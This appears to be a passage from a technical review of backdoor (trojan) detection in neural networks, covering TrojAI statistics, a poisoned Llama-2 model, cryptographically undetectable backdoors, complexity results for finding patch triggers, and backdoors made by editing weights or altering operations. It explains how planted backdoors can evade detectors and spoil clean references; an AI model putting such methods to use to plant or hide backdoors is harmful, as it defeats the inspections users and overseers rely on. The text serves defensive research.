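The TrojAI team also trained a vision transformer on more than a million satellite pictures and checked whether its errors depended on the time of day, the month, the cloud cover or the location. For two groups of n and n′ pictures with error rates p and p′, they calculated

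z = (p − p′) / √[ p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′) ]

where p\* is the error rate in both groups together. For military facilities, pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rest with a z-score of −14.3, and pictures from one band of longitudes had a z-score of −15.5.

A difference with such a score is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small. With 40,000 pictures in each group, error rates of 30% and 35% would give a z-score of about −15, while a planted trigger can raise the error rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. The team also tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result. Pictures taken at 8:00 may come disproportionately from certain regions, in which case the hour itself would not be the cause. Reese and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and leave it for later to test whether networks with high scores produce more false alarms.

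Their chapter on natural trojans in large language models examines only planted backdoors. Besides the Gemma-2 models described earlier, it covers one poisoned Llama-2 model, which the team tested on a single request with and without the trigger. The trigger got a large share of the model's attention, but without a clean Llama-2 for comparison, the team can't tell how much attention such an odd word would normally get. They leave natural backdoors in these models to future work.

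### Red signs and blue signs in one class

Bajcsy and colleagues suggest that some clean networks mislead detectors because one class contains two distinct groups of pictures. If the class "stop" includes both red and blue signs, for example, the network has to give the same answer to two quite different sets of pictures, and its internal states may split accordingly. In a poisoned network, the class "speed limit" has a similar split between real speed limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square. A detector that has learned to associate such splits with backdoors would flag both networks.

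Researchers could test this hypothesis with three groups of clean networks that differ only in the colours of the training signs in one class. Those signs would all be red for the first group, half red and half blue for the second, and spread evenly from red through purple to blue for the third. The third group is needed because a wider range of colours can change utilization even without a split. If detectors flagged the second group more often than the third, the split itself would be the cause.

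Bajcsy and colleagues also point out that relabelling one of the two groups would turn the split into a real backdoor. If the blue stop signs were labelled "speed limit", blue would be the trigger. The clean and poisoned networks would then learn from the same pictures, so exposure to the trigger could not explain a difference between them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a customer pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key with which it can change any input slightly and thereby change the answer. Whether the customer can detect the backdoor depends partly on what the customer can see:

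- **Black-box undetectability:** the inspector can submit inputs and read the answers, but cannot look inside the network.
- **White-box undetectability:** the inspector has the full description of the network, including every weight.

In both cases, the inspector can use any test that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The backdoor is undetectable if no such test can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing.

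The black-box theorem covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. Even an inspector who can query both the original network and the backdoored one cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ, so a perfect clean reference doesn't help. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone else make new ones. But this construction isn't designed to hide the backdoor from someone who examines the network's components.

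The white-box theorem covers a much narrower set of networks. They have one hidden layer of cosine functions and are trained with random Fourier features, a method that draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output weights. The company leaves the training data and algorithm unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers. The theorem assumes that certain problems of finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assuming instead that a faint pattern in noisy data is hard to find.

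#### What the white-box theorem means for utilization

Utilization can be calculated in polynomial time, so the white-box theorem applies to it. For the networks the theorem covers, a researcher could not use fingerprints made from ordinary images to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, even with hundreds of each.

In the cosine construction, the same change triggers the backdoor for every input, so an inspector who obtains one triggered input and its original can find the key. The inspector could then run the poisoned model on triggered inputs (condition D).

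Even so, utilization could miss the backdoor. The key reverses the sign of each hidden cosine, which flips every bit in a state. This only relabels the states, so the entropy stays the same, although comparing one input's states before and after the change would reveal the reversal. The backdoor also acts on the entire hidden layer, so there is no small group of channels to find.

#### Why ordinary data poisoning is a different case

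The theorems prove only that some backdoors are undetectable. An attacker who poisons training data has to rely on training to write the rule into the weights, which may leave traces. Goldwasser and colleagues say that data poisoning is probably detectable, because earlier defences can expose it by looking for unusual directions in the data's internal representations. High detection scores in several TrojAI rounds also show that many poisoned networks leave traces.

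The networks in the white-box theorem also differ from a ResNet101, in which training changes the weights of every layer. It is an open question whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive such training.

Bajcsy and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they summarize it as proof that "finding a trojan cannot be solved in polynomial time" for a class of ReLU networks. The result applies to specially planted backdoors and depends on unproven assumptions.

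### How hard it is to find a patch trigger

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies a more general problem, deciding whether a network has a patch trigger at all. We are given a ReLU network N, the position of the patch, a finite list of values that each patch pixel may take, a set of allowed inputs and a target class t. The question is whether

there is a patch τ such that, for every allowed input x, N(x with τ) = t

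Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts problems by how "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. Solving a problem in NP, such as looking for a small graph inside a larger one, only means deciding whether there is a solution that can be checked quickly. Checking a given patch means deciding whether it works for every input, which is about as hard as certifying that a network is robust. Finding a trigger combines the two, because it means deciding whether there is a patch that works for every input. A 5-by-5 patch of black or white pixels has 2^25 versions, about 34 million, and checking even one of them can be hard.

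"Complete" means that the problem belongs to this level and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Therefore, no procedure can solve it exactly with a polynomial number of robustness checks unless the levels of the hierarchy collapse into each other, which most experts consider unlikely.

#### Why practical detectors can still work

This is a worst-case result about methods that must be right for every possible network, so it does not rule out a fast detector that is right about most of them. The networks in the proof encode logical puzzles, and networks trained on traffic signs may be much easier to check.

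The problem as defined also differs from the one an inspector wants to solve. The definition doesn't count a patch that works on 99% of inputs as a trigger, although such a patch would be very useful to an attacker. And it ignores where a patch came from, so even with a perfect solution, an inspector couldn't tell a natural backdoor from a planted one.

Wurm notes that neither this result nor the cryptographic one implies the other. A problem can be hard in the worst case even if most planted triggers are easy to find, and a well-hidden backdoor in one kind of network doesn't show how hard the worst case is.

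#### Triggers that fall between the allowed values

Many scanners let each patch pixel take any value on a continuous scale, because this makes optimization easier. Wurm uses a small network to show that this can produce a false trigger. The patch is a single pixel that can only be 0 or 1, and neither value works as a trigger. A value of ½ does work, because the part of the network that detects 0 and the part that detects 1 are then both inactive. He suggests this may explain why scanners sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

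The explanation applies only to triggers restricted to a few values. Ordinary digital images have brightness levels from 0 to 255, and level 127 is close enough to ½ to work in this network as well. A scanner that found it in such an image would have found a real natural backdoor. It is an open question whether the problem is equally hard when patch values are continuous.

### Backdoors without poisoned training data

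Reese and colleagues include direct changes to the weights and changes to the architecture among the ways to backdoor a model. The NIST method looks for where a network encodes triggered training images, but there may be no such images for backdoors made in these ways.

#### Edited weights

Editing the weights of a finished network leaves its computation graph unchanged. An inspector who has the original file can subtract its weights from the suspect's to see exactly which units differ. Without that file, the inspector could repeat the original training run, but only an exact repetition would reproduce the unedited weights. Comparing the suspect with a clean network trained from another random start would not isolate the edit, because the two networks' weights would differ almost everywhere even without it.

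Comparing single units is the most promising approach for this kind of backdoor. An edit that matters only when the trigger is present may leave the whole-graph fingerprint for ordinary images unchanged. With triggered images, however, the inspector could compare the states of individual units, then follow the affected ones along the graph's arrows to find which subgraph carries the signal.

Working out what an attacker could do by changing a network's weights is much harder than finding out what someone has done to a particular file. Wurm examines whether any weight change within set limits could push a network's output into a forbidden range. Answering this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It is just as hard when the limits are very tight, and even when the network has no ReLUs or other non-linear operations.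 The usual verification problems are easy for such networks, but this one is hard because unknown weights multiply unknown activations. The proof requires some weights to be used in two places, as convolution weights are.

#### Changed operations

The black-box construction by Goldwasser and colleagues puts the backdoor in the graph itself. An additional component runs beside the original classifier and overrides its output when it detects a triggered input. The whole-graph level is the best place to look for this component, because comparing the operations and arrows with a trusted design would reveal it without running any images. The component also forms a subgraph that the inspector can examine separately. But a comparison that matches units by name could miss it, because the clean network has no corresponding units.

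If someone instead changes what an existing operation calculates, the graph may look unchanged. The inspector then has to check each operation's definition, or compare its output with that of a trusted version on the same input.

Changed operations can also spoil the clean reference. If a researcher trains a new network on clean data but builds it from the altered graph, the new network will contain the backdoor too. Both networks will respond to the trigger, so the four-way subtraction will remove the backdoor's effect along with the ordinary effect of the picture. The reference therefore needs a trusted architecture as well as clean training data.
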